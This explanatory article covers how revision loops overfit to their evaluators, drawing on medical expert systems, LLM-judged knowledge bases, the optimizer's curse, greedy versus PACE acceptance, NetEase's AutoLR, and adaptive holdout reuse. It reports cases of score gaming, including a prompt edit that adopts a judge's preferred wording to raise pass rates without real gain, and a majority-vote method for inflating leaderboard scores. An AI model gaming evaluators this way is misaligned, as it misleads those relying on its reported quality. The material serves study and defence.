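# Overfitting to an evaluator when revisions are guided by earlier results

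## How a revision loop and its evaluator work

Overfitting to an evaluator happens when people or programs repeatedly revise something based on the evaluator's scores, and the scores rise more than the quality they are meant to measure. The thing being revised may be a statistical model, a set of diagnostic rules, a language model's instructions or a philosophical theory. The evaluator, which assigns the scores, may be a set of test cases with a rule for marking them, a human judge, a language model acting as judge, or a body of accepted verdicts on examples.

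A furniture retailer might have a knowledge base of written rules about delivery, returns and repairs. A program answers customers' questions from these rules, and an editor maintains them. After every edit, the program answers the same 200 test questions, and a language model marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The editor then gets a report with the number of right answers and the failures. The editor keeps the edit if that number has gone up, and otherwise undoes it and tries something else. This cycle is called a revision loop. The current version of the knowledge base is the incumbent, and the edited version that might replace it is the candidate.

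### Loops old and new

People ran such loops long before language models. Politakis and Weiss (1982), in *A System for Empirical Experimentation with Expert Knowledge*, described SEEK, a program that helped a medical expert refine the rules of a system for diagnosing rheumatic diseases. In their worked example, the rules got 89 of 121 stored patient cases right (74%), but only 9 of the 33 cases of mixed connective tissue disease. SEEK searched the misdiagnosed cases for rules that had only just failed to apply, and listed edits to those rules that might correct the diagnoses. The first edit on the list was to Rule 56, which required three major findings for a "possible" diagnosis. Lowering the requirement to two raised the number of correct diagnoses among the 33 cases to 17 without changing the number for the other diseases, so the total rose to 97 (80%). The expert could then accept or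 reject the change.

The 80% comes from the same 121 patients whose misdiagnoses prompted the edit, so it is weak evidence about new patients. Politakis and Weiss warned against tailoring rules solely to the stored cases. In their loop, the expert also considered only edits that agreed with medical knowledge, a safeguard that many later loops lack. *SEEK2* (Ginsberg, Weiss and Politakis, 1985) later took a more general and automatic approach to the same task.

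A language model can now do the editing. *scicode-lint* (2026) presents a tool that uses written questions to detect methodological bugs in scientific Python code. Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, writes and revises the questions. One part of the loop runs the tool on about 120 files from 38 published papers, checks each finding, sorts the false alarms into themes and recommends changes, which Claude then applies. The human developer starts each step but edits no question by hand. Over three rounds, the tool's precision, the share of its findings that were real bugs, rose from 20% to 45% to 62% on the files that supplied the feedback.

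*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a four-phase cycle for language-model applications: define the requirements, test, diagnose the failures, and fix them. It argues that understanding why a case failed matters more than a single accuracy figure. This is good advice for finding faults, but diagnosis is also the step that carries the most information about the test cases into the next version.

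### The loop in one line

Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, modelled this process with a formula that, in slightly different letters, reads:

h(t+1) = U(h(t), g(h(t), D))

Here h(t) is the version after t rounds, which for the retailer means the complete text of the rules. D is the set of test cases, the 200 questions with their reference answers. The feedback function g takes the current version and the cases, and returns what the reviser sees. U is the reviser, the whole process that turns the current version and its feedback into the next version. Hubis and colleagues had a human developer in mind for U and treated this person as deterministic, so that the same version and feedback always lead to the same next version. People aren't quite deterministic, but the simplification makes it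 possible to count how many different versions the feedback could lead to.

U also includes the rule for accepting a candidate. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) covers agents that modify their own harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. A candidate that passes validation replaces the current version. Otherwise the current version stays, so h(t+1) = h(t). In the theory, a good replacement must have a higher expected reward across all the tasks users will bring, which a finite validation set can only estimate.

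How much the editor learns about D depends on g. If g returns nothing, the editor cannot adapt the rules to D. If g returns only "pass" or "fail", the editor receives one of two possible messages each round. A total out of 200 has 201 possible values, and a list of the failed questions has 2^200. Reading the questions themselves gives the editor still more information. The system in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) sends developers only pass or fail after each change, so that they can reuse the same test data more times before needing new data.

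### The person reading the report

Test questions can shape a system even if the developer keeps them out of every training run. Suppose question 117 is whether a customer can return a mattress after sleeping on it. The reference answer is yes, within 60 nights, but the knowledge base has no rule about this and the program answers no. The editor reads the failure, looks up the company's terms and adds a rule on used mattresses. This involves no training and changes no parameters, but the editor would not have added the rule if question 117 had been about chair legs.

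Test data have influenced the next version if replacing D with another 200 questions would have made that version come out differently. The editor's reading and judgement are part of U, and D influences the rules through them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, similarly describes ordinary model building as a closed feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set.

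Sometimes D influences only the choice between versions. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) examined research on models that learn to place similar items close together, and found that most papers used no separate data for making this choice. Researchers instead checked accuracy on the test set at intervals during training and reported the best figure. Even if no training update used the test images, they still influenced the result because they determined which point in training was reported.

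The influence also builds up. Version h(2) comes from h(1) and its report on D, and h(1) came from h(0) and its report on D. An editor who takes over at version 2 and never opens a test report still starts from rules shaped by two reports. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) makes the same point about published image classifiers, since each carries some information about the shared test set and newer models inherit it. A version's lineage is the version together with all the earlier versions and results that influenced it.

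### Overfitting, development sets and holdouts

None of this is overfitting yet, because the mattress rule is correct and will help customers whose questions are not on the list. A version overfits to the extent that its score comes from fitting peculiarities of the evaluator, without a matching gain in the quality the evaluator stands for. In the extreme case, a knowledge base has 200 entries, each copying one test question and its reference answer. It scores 100% but is useless to customers who ask anything else. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, describes the mathematical equivalent in curve-fitting. For any n measurements of one quantity against different values of another, a polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes exactly through every point, including any wrong ones. New measurements will almost certainly miss the curve.

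Real cases are less obvious, and researchers need a way to measure them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compares two runs that select hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. One run selects them using test-set results, and the other using results on separate validation data. Both are then scored on the test set, and the overfitting is how much higher the first run scores. For the retailer, this would mean two editors who start from the same rules, one with reports on the 200 questions and the other with reports on a different 200. Both would be scored at the end on the original 200. Because both editors have the same judge, the comparison would miss any weakness in the judge that both exploit.

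The retailer's 200 questions work as a development set, meaning cases whose results the reviser sees and uses, although the retailer calls them a test set. Cases used only to choose between versions are commonly called a "validation set". In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) recommends splitting a large development set into an "Eyeball" part, which the developer reads, and a "Blackbox" part, which the developer does not. According to a set of notes on the book, *Reference from Machine Learning Yarning by Andrew Ng* (2019), a much better score on the Eyeball part than on the Blackbox part is a sign that the developer has overfitted to the examples they read. The Blackbox part still influences the system if its scores decide which edits are kept.

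A holdout is a stricter kind of test set, made up of cases whose results have influenced no choice about the version being tested. *scicode-lint* keeps a separate set of papers and labelled notebooks as a holdout and never uses their results to revise its detection questions. *A Methodology for Evaluating RAG Systems* (2024), on systems that retrieve documents before answering, holds that once developers have used a holdout and then refined the system, they must create a new one. The same 200 questions can therefore be a holdout for version 12 and a development set for version 13, if the version 12 results guided the changes.

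Testing each version on a new held-out set still leaves developers free to choose when to stop. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) describes an engine for disguising personal data. Its developers tested each version on a new held-out set, analysed the errors, wrote a new version and drew another set. They acknowledge that this amounts to continuing until a set passes. To prevent that, they decided in advance that set 7 would be the last and that they would publish its result whatever it was, and set 7 did not pass every threshold.

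### Two gaps between the score and the quality

Suppose the retailer's current version scores 82% on the 200 questions. The company then collects 2,000 new questions from the same source and runs the same judge on them, and the score is 77%. Finally, experienced staff go through a large sample of the answers and find that only 70% would have given the customer correct help. The distance from 82 to 70 has two parts:

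observed score − true quality = (observed score − expected score) + (expected score − true quality)

82 − 70 = (82 − 77) + (77 − 70)

The expected score is the average score the same evaluator would give the version on new cases, and 77% is an estimate of it. The 5-point gap between the observed and expected scores is sampling error, and the 7-point gap between the expected score and true quality is evaluator bias.

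Sampling error occurs even without a revision loop. If a version's expected score is 77% and its editor has never seen the questions, about 95% of random sets of 200 questions will give it a score between 71% and 83%. According to Hubis and colleagues, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) cases are enough for a set that developers use once to give a score within ε of the expected score with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the version's accuracy. Getting within 5 points with 95% probability would therefore take 738 questions, far more than the retailer has. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns against treating test error as the true error rate, because test error is only an estimate and treating it as exact hides both sampling noise and reuse of the test set.

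If a version doesn't depend on the test cases, the sampling error in its score averages out to zero over many possible test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, call this independence arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning. A revision loop breaks it in two ways, both of which bias scores upwards: keeping the version with the highest noisy score (selection bias), and using earlier results on the same cases to design new versions (adaptive reuse).

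Fresh cases reveal sampling error because the luck in the old cases does not carry over to them. Scores on the fresh cases have sampling error too, under 2 points either way for 2,000 questions. The fresh cases must also come from the same source as the old ones, since otherwise the score can fall just because the questions are harder. Recht and colleagues carefully repeated the original procedure when they built a new test set of images, but still could not claim that the two sets came from exactly the same distribution.

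None of this removes evaluator bias. Suppose the judge gives higher marks to answers that open with "According to our policy", and the editor, after a few reports, has written a rule that makes every answer open that way. The 2,000 new answers will open that way too and get the same higher marks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar case in a production system. A prompt change introduced the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

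An evaluator's bias does not affect the choice between versions if it is the same for all of them. In Wahi's example, a judge adds a constant to every true score, which makes the scores wrong but leaves the ranking correct. But if an edit raises the bias, the loop can keep that edit even when the true score has not improved.

The bias can also come from the source of the cases. Every fresh set for the pseudonymisation engine came from one generator, and the engine's developers concede that each cycle fitted it more closely to that generator. Williamson finds the same problem in philosophy, where the cases are thought experiments and the evaluator is the accepted verdict on each. If a wrong verdict comes from a mental shortcut that all humans share, asking more people will produce the same wrong verdict. He compares this to a repeatable experiment with a hidden design flaw.

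To find evaluator bias, the retailer needs a different evaluator, such as the staff who read the answers, though they also make mistakes. Wahi calls true reward an idealization and asks researchers to state what their independent check measures.

### What an honest score leaves open

New questions and a better judge can largely show whether 82% is inflated, but not whether each rule still has support. The editor added the mattress rule because the company's terms allowed such returns. Suppose the company later withdraws that term and nobody updates the reference answer to question 117. Deleting the rule would then lower the score, so the rule stays even though the terms no longer support it. To notice this, someone would need the rule's provenance, the record of the evidence and earlier entries on which it rests.

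The two problems can occur separately. A knowledge base might have an inflated score even though every rule in it comes straight from the company's current terms. Another might score as well on new questions as on the old ones but contain dozens of rules that nobody can trace.

After 40 rounds, the rules answer most of the 200 questions correctly, as expected, because the editor kept changing them until they did. Philosophers of science disagree about how much support a theory gains from results that its creators already knew and designed it to fit. If such results provide little support, the retailer needs another reason to trust version 40, and a complete record of all 40 edits would not be enough on its own.

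## Why the best-scoring revision is usually overrated

Suppose the furniture retailer's editor writes 50 versions of the rules before testing any, tests them all on the same 200 questions, and keeps the highest-scoring one. No result can influence how a version is written, so there is no adaptive reuse. Suppose also that the judge never makes a mistake, so there is no evaluator bias. The winning score will still be too high on average because of selection bias.

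### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Each version's score s(i) is its true accuracy a(i) plus a sampling error e(i):

s(i) = a(i) + e(i)

Over many possible sets of 200 questions, every e(i) averages zero, so no single version's score is biased. Now let w be the version with the highest score. Its score is at least as high as the score of whichever version is truly best, and the truly best version's score averages out to its true accuracy. This gives

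average of s(w) ≥ highest a(i) ≥ average of a(w)

The second step holds because no winner can be more accurate than the best version in the group. So the winner's score overstates its accuracy on average, unless one version is so far ahead that it always wins. A version can score high because its rules are good or because the questions happened to suit it, and picking the highest score favours both.

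The bias is easiest to calculate if all 50 versions are equally good, with a true accuracy of, say, 70%. The standard error of a score on 200 questions, the typical size of its sampling error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring version will therefore score about 7.3 points too high, at 77.3%. The editor would report a 7-point improvement even though the true accuracy was still 70%.

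The expected overstatement grows slowly with the number of versions, from 5.0 points with 10 versions to 10.5 with 1,000. Adding questions reduces it faster. Four times as many questions halve the standard error, so with 50 versions tested on 800 questions, the expected overstatement would be about 3.6 points.

Independence is the unrealistic part. All 50 versions answer the same questions, and if the set happens to contain many hard ones, every score drops together. Luck that all versions share cannot decide which one wins. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the bias becomes

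7.3 × √(1 − ρ) points

The correlation, ρ, depends on how often two versions differ, meaning that one gets a question right and the other gets it wrong. Two unrelated versions with 70% accuracy would differ on 42% of questions, but edited copies of the same text differ much less. If any two of the 50 differ on 10% of questions, ρ is 0.76 and the bias is 3.6 points. If they differ on only 2%, the bias falls to 1.6 points. But versions that differ on 2% of questions can't be more than 2 points apart in true accuracy, so the bias is nearly as big as the largest possible gain.

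### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The decision maker should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased before the choice. With three options of equal true value and independent errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average.

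The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put it at 0.54 standard errors when the true values lie one standard error apart, and at 0.21 when they lie two apart. The chance of picking the truly best option rises from 33% when the true values are equal to 73% and 92% in these two cases. Because of a simulation error, the 2006 paper had put the disappointment at only 0.22 and 0.05, so the bias fades more slowly than that paper suggested. If the retailer's three versions were spaced 3.2 points apart, which is one standard error, the winner would still be overrated by about 1.7 points.

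Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst had reason to expect before seeing it. Suppose the retailer's versions have true accuracies that vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the errors are independent. The correction keeps a fraction of each version's distance from 70:

2² / (2² + 3.24²) = 0.28

A version that scored 77.3% then gets a corrected estimate of about 72%. The correction doesn't change the ranking here because every version was tested on the same number of questions, but it can when the numbers differ. For example, a version that scored 80% on 50 questions gets a corrected estimate of 70.9%, and one that scored 76% on 800 questions gets 73.6%, so the second is the better choice.

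The analyst can estimate the 2-point figure from the candidates themselves, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler's paper used this method. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) recalls a similar article, co-written by the post's author and published a year later, that used it too. If the 50 scores have a standard deviation of 3.8 points and sampling error alone would produce 3.2, that leaves a standard deviation of about 2 for true differences, because variances add (3.8² ≈ 3.2² + 2²). If the scores' standard deviation is only 3.2, the editor has no evidence that any version is better than another.

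A simpler remedy is to test the winner once on fresh questions. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) criticises earlier systems for reporting the highest pass rate over many rounds, which counts the luckiest noise as part of the gain. Its own system scores the final version once on a sealed holdout.

### When the choice itself goes wrong

If all 50 versions are equally good, the editor who picks the top scorer gets a score that is too high, but the knowledge base is no worse than the alternatives. When the versions differ in quality, noise can also lead the editor to pick a bad one.

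Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with artificial data, for which they could calculate the true error. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 cases each and, on each one, tuned a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to lower its cross-validation error. (Cross-validation splits the data into parts and tests each part with a model trained on the rest.) On average, the cross-validation error kept falling as tuning went on, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

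They found the same thing on real data. On 13 standard benchmarks, they compared a simple classifier, which used one scale setting for all input variables, with a flexible one that had a separate setting for each. The flexible classifier includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But it did significantly better on only one benchmark, while the simple one did significantly better on most. On the heart-disease data, the flexible classifier had the better selection score, with a cross-validated squared error of 37.0 against 42.6, but it misclassified 22.8% of new cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple one.

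Cawley and Talbot concluded that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias. A bias that is the same for every version doesn't change the ranking, as in Wahi's example. But a score that varies widely between samples can rank the wrong version first, even if it is unbiased. A retailer choosing between versions may therefore do better with a slightly biased judge and 2,000 questions than with a perfect judge and 200 questions.

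Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed the records of seven earlier tuning studies to see how often tuning makes things worse. They defined overtuning as the difference in true error between the final incumbent and the best incumbent found during the search. To compare runs, they divided this by the largest true improvement over the starting configuration. Suppose the retailer's first version has a true accuracy of 70%, a later incumbent reaches 74%, and the final one scores higher on the validation questions but has a true accuracy of 72%. The overtuning is 2 points and the relative overtuning is 2/4, or 0.5. A relative overtuning above 1 means the final version is worse than the first.

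About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and about 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% were above 1, which means tuning left the user with a worse configuration than the starting one. Overtuning ranged from almost none in one study to more than half the runs in two others.

These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent beat the first configuration by at least 0.001 on test data. Schneider and colleagues had to exclude them because dividing by an improvement of almost zero makes the measure meaningless. But the excluded runs include any in which every later incumbent was worse than the first. The 10% therefore applies only to searches that found a measurable improvement, and a revision loop that has run out of real improvements could do worse.

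In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs, longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, though the effect levelled off. The odds were roughly half as high with data sets of 5,000 cases as with data sets of 500. Repeated cross-validation cut the odds by nearly 40% compared with a single validation split. Reserving extra cases just for the final choice is less clearly useful. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this made the final models worse because it left less data for the search.

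### Keeping whatever scores higher

Most revision loops test one candidate at a time instead of choosing among 50 versions at the end. They keep a candidate if it scores higher than the current version, a rule often called greedy acceptance.

If the editor tests the 50 equally good versions one by one in this way, the last incumbent is the version with the highest score, so it is overrated by the same 7.3 points. Ignoring ties, the tenth version has a 1 in 10 chance of replacing the incumbent, because each of the ten versions tested so far is equally likely to have the top score. Adding up the corresponding chances for the second through fiftieth versions gives an average of 3.5 replacements. The editor's log would therefore typically contain three or four apparent improvements, each with a higher score than the last, even though all the versions are equally good.

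Real edits usually start from the incumbent and change only some of the answers. Suppose an edit changes the result on 20 of the 200 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The edit is worthless, but it has a 41% chance of gaining more questions than it loses, in which case greedy acceptance keeps it. If each change instead has a 45% chance of being a gain, the edit lowers true accuracy by 1 point but is still accepted 25% of the time. An edit that raises true accuracy by 1 point is accepted 59% of the time. With 200 questions, greedy acceptance is only slightly better than tossing a coin for edits of the size an editor would normally make.

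Whether this continues round after round depends on the scoring. If the program always gives the same answers and the editor compares each candidate with the incumbent's old score, an incumbent with a lucky score becomes harder to beat and acceptances get rarer. If the program's answers vary from run to run and both versions are retested every round, the accepted candidate's lucky score doesn't carry over to the next comparison. The loop can then keep accepting worthless edits at about the same rate, roughly 20 in 50 rounds.

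### Why accepted errors cost more

If the editor rejects a good edit, the knowledge base stays the same, and the same idea can come up again. But if it accepts a useless or harmful rule, later edits build on that rule, and every later candidate has to beat a version that contains it.

If the editor keeps the old score, later versions have to beat it, so one lucky acceptance can cause a series of wrong rejections. Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 70% but a lucky score of 77.3%. A new version with a true accuracy of 73% is 3 points better, but on average it will score more than 4 points lower than the incumbent did. If its errors are independent of the incumbent's, it has only about a 1 in 12 chance of beating that score.

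This asymmetry doesn't always hold. An editor who can easily undo a bad rule and expects many small gains may reasonably tolerate some false acceptances to avoid missing those gains. The asymmetry is strongest in automatic loops, where nobody goes back to check old changes.

### PACE: acceptance as a bet

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested greedy acceptance on small Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models solved school mathematics problems, and their weights stayed fixed. In each round, another language model proposed one edit to their instructions, and the loop kept or rejected it based on the same 40 development questions. A separate set of 120 audit questions measured whether each accepted edit had helped, but did not influence any decision. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit questions stayed the same or fell.

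In one group of runs, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction into the starting prompt, so that removing it would greatly raise accuracy, and ran each setting with five random seeds. Another group had no such improvement built in, and the models' answers varied from run to run, as they usually do in deployed systems. Each setting in that group had three seeds.

| Runs | Model | Rule | Edits kept per run | False acceptances | Change in audited accuracy |
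|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain | 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points |
| Planted gain | 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 points |
| Planted gain | 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points |
| Planted gain | 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 points |
| No planted gain | 0.5B | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points |
| No planted gain | 0.5B | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 points |
| No planted gain | 1.5B | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points |
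| No planted gain | 1.5B | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 point |
| No planted gain | 3B | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 points |
| No planted gain | 3B | PACE | 0.0 | none kept | 0 points |

The clearest result is that greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run when there was little or nothing to gain, while PACE kept almost none. (Each 33% figure is based on about one accepted edit.) The harm from these edits is less certain. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, but the middle model's 3-point loss is well within the variation between seeds, and the largest model lost nothing even though the audit labelled every accepted edit false. PACE's 20-point advantage on the largest model with a planted gain is also within seed variation. With only 120 questions, the audit will have mislabelled some edits with small effects.

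PACE compares the incumbent and the candidate on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. A question counts as a win if only the candidate gets it right and a loss if only the incumbent does. The test treats each of these questions as a bet. The candidate starts with a wealth of 1, which the test multiplies by 1.5 for each win and by 0.5 for each loss, and the loop accepts the candidate as soon as its wealth reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since they bring the wealth to 25.6, while seven bring it only to 17.1. With one early loss the candidate needs ten wins, and with two it needs eleven.

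If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss. With equal chances, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1 however long the betting goes on. Such a candidate therefore reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. If it did so more often, stopping at 20 would give an average wealth above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible with fair bets. This result, Ville's inequality, holds whenever the betting stops, so the loop can check after every question and stop early without raising the 5% limit. An ordinary significance test with a fixed number of questions doesn't allow this.

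PACE misses small gains. An edit that wins 12 of the retailer's questions and loses 8 has a net gain of 2 points on 200 questions, but its wealth ends at 1.5¹² × 0.5⁸, or about 0.51, so it fails unless the wins come in an early streak. With these multipliers, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the questions on which the two versions differ. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them and greedy acceptance recovered all 18, though 17% of greedy's acceptances were false. The paper recommends against PACE where gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than accepting a useless edit.

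An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE in both main experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring real evidence rather than from the betting. PACE used about 18% fewer question evaluations than greedy acceptance because it stops as soon as the wealth is high enough.

*PACE* is the work of one independent researcher, ZayxShawn, and was tested on one family of small models with a handful of seeds. Its 5% limit applies to each decision separately. A loop that tests 100 worthless candidates could still accept up to five on average, and the chance of at least one error in a run is much higher than 5%. The proof also assumes that a worthless candidate has no better than an even chance of winning each question where the versions differ. An editor who has read question 117 and writes a rule for it will win that question whether or not the rule helps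 on others. ZayxShawn acknowledges that no theorem in the paper covers candidates designed from earlier results on the same questions, and relies on the experiments for that case.

### The "KEEP ratchet" at NetEase

Evidence from industry is harder to interpret. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese games company NetEase that revises the recommendation models in the company's gaming-community app. Language models propose changes and write the code, and fixed programs then train the new model and score it on stored data. If the score rises by at least a set minimum and certain protected measures don't fall too far, the system marks the change KEEP and adds it to the working code. It stores changes with smaller gains without adding them to the working code, and discards the rest.

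The audit recovered 1,586 completed evaluations from several months of logs. AutoLR kept 3.8% of the changes for one of the app's two feeds and 5.0% for the other, about 70 in all. It could decide whether to keep a change based on a single run. The software could raise the minimum improvement required according to how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same model, but this noise calibration was switched off.

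Zhang and colleagues compared a minimum of 0.001 with the spread of all the recorded score changes. The middle half of the changes spanned 0.00126 for one feed and 0.00120 for the other, so the minimum was about as large as the ordinary differences between candidates. This would be worrying if most of those differences were noise, but the spread can't show whether they were, because it comes from different changes, some of them surely better than others, and not from repeated runs of the same model. Zhang and colleagues used 0.001 as a common reference because many records lacked the original threshold, so it may not have been the minimum in force for every decision.

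The low share of accepted changes doesn't rule out noise either. If all the differences were noise, normally distributed around zero, about 13% to 14% of candidates would have passed the 0.001 threshold, but only 4.7% and 8.5% did. An overrated incumbent would also lower the share, because its lucky score makes later candidates look worse than they are. Many of the changes may also have been harmful.

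The archive cannot show how much of AutoLR's apparent progress was noise, because it has too few repeated runs of the same version to measure the noise and no estimate of how many KEEP decisions were wrong. Nine changes had positive reported results in live tests with users, which is better evidence that the system found some real improvements. However, engineers had picked those changes, and the surviving records don't reliably link them to the offline decisions.

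Zhang and colleagues warn of a "KEEP ratchet", in which each falsely accepted change becomes the baseline for later experiments, and accepted scores can keep climbing without a matching improvement. They see the immediate harm as wasted experiments and a search that starts from the wrong place, since people still decide what reaches users. They recommend a second run under the same conditions before any change enters the working code, and accepting no changes when nobody has measured the noise. They have not tested either safeguard. A second run would expose luck in the training, but if it used the same stored data, a candidate that first won through luck on that data would probably win again.

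## How repeated feedback fits revisions to the test

Most editors test one version and use the result to write the next, rather than writing all 50 before testing any. This adaptive reuse of the test can inflate a score far more than picking the highest-scoring version from a finished list.

### Why counting the tests is not enough

Statisticians have a simple correction for a list of versions fixed in advance. For one version written without sight of the questions, the chance that its score on n random questions is more than ε away from its expected score is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k versions, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most k times as large:

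2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The correction assumes that the k versions would have been the same no matter which questions the company had drawn. If version 2 depends on version 1's score, different questions could have led to a different version 2. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that the formula no longer applies in that case.

An analysis can be adaptive even if the analyst runs only one test. Suppose the retailer's questions cover delivery, returns, repairs and payment, and the editor wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. The editor sees that the biggest gain is on returns and tests whether that gain is significant at the 5% level. If delivery had shown the biggest gain, the editor would have tested delivery instead. When the two versions are equally good on all four topics, the chance of a false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

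Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths" in a 2013 paper. They point out in its title that the problem can arise without a "fishing expedition", even if the researcher stated the hypothesis ahead of time. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) describe the traditional view that a valid correction has to cover every test the analyst would have run if the data had come out differently. That is easy with four topics but often impractical in a complicated analysis.

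### A majority vote of random answers

A construction from Blum and Hardt's paper shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, each with two possible answers, and participants see only their total score. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 answer sheets filled in by coin toss, then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so a sheet with 48.5% becomes one with 51.5%. The final sheet gives each item the majority answer from the 200 sheets.

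The standard error of a score on 1,000 items is 1.58 points, and a random sheet's score differs from 50% by 1.26 points on average. After the reversals, an average sheet therefore has 51.26% of its answers right. On any one item, about 102.5 of the 200 votes are right on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1 votes, so the majority is right on about 64% of the items. On new items, the same person would still be tossing coins, so the true accuracy is 50%.

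If the person had simply submitted the best of the 200 random sheets, it would have scored about 54%. The two methods also respond differently to more attempts. With 800 sheets, the best one would overstate its accuracy by 5 points and the majority vote by 26. For the majority vote, the overstatement is roughly

0.32 × √(k/n)

as long as k, the number of sheets, is well below n, the number of items.

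Counting the number of tests does not account for this overfitting. A single random sheet has less than a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of scoring 64%, and multiplying by the 201 sheets submitted barely changes that. But the final sheet could have been any of 2²⁰⁰ sheets (about 10⁶⁰), one for each pattern of reversals, and the earlier scores reveal which pattern fits the answer key. Only the last sheet depends on earlier scores, so one adaptive step is enough to cause the overfitting.

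Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which would give about 60% in this example. They simulated a competition with 12,000 items, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking. The reported accuracy rose well above 50%, while accuracy on the other 8,000 items stayed close to 50%. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as the competition site Kaggle did, does not prevent this, because the construction works as long as the reported scores are within about 1/√n of the exact ones, or 3.2 points for 1,000 items.

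Ordinary modelling can overfit a test, just as revisions made by coin toss can. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 variables, none of which had any relation to the outcome. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the outcome in the same direction on both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined their votes into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, though its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst had checked each variable against the holdout, which looks like good practice, but had then used the same holdout to score the classifier.

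### How many cases are enough

Suppose the retailer wants the scores of all 50 versions to be within 5 points of their expected scores, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is not. If the editor fixes the versions in advance, the correction for multiple tests gives

ln(2 × 50 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,520 cases

A set of 1,520 cases is only about twice the 738 needed for a single version. If each version depends on the results of the one before, the editor can restore the guarantee by testing every version on its own fresh set of 1,520 cases, which takes about 76,000 cases in total. Hubis and colleagues give both formulas and treat the second as the baseline to improve on.

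The editor can batch the edits by writing ten versions at a time and seeing no scores until all ten are ready. Each batch is then a list fixed in advance, so five batches need five fresh test sets, or about 7,600 cases. Dwork and colleagues developed a more elaborate method that works even if nobody knows where one batch ends and the next begins, and that uses up data only when adaptivity causes overfitting.

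Reusing one test set for every version and reporting exact scores gives no better guarantee than using a fresh set each time. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) state in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* that exact averages are only sure to be accurate if the number of cases is at least proportional to k/α², where k is the number of adaptive questions and α is the permitted error. The number of cases needed for fresh sets grows at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. They proved that answers with carefully chosen noise need only about √k/α² cases, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from 50 versions to 5,000 would then multiply the number of cases needed by about 10 instead of 100.

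Less accurate answers lead to more reliable conclusions. In the majority-vote example, suppose the test's operator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each of the 200 scores. About 40% of the sheets are then reversed when they should be kept, or kept when they should be reversed. The final sheet has only about 54% of the items right, and getting back to 64% would take about 2,200 sheets. The drawback is that every honest participant also gets scores that are typically several points off.

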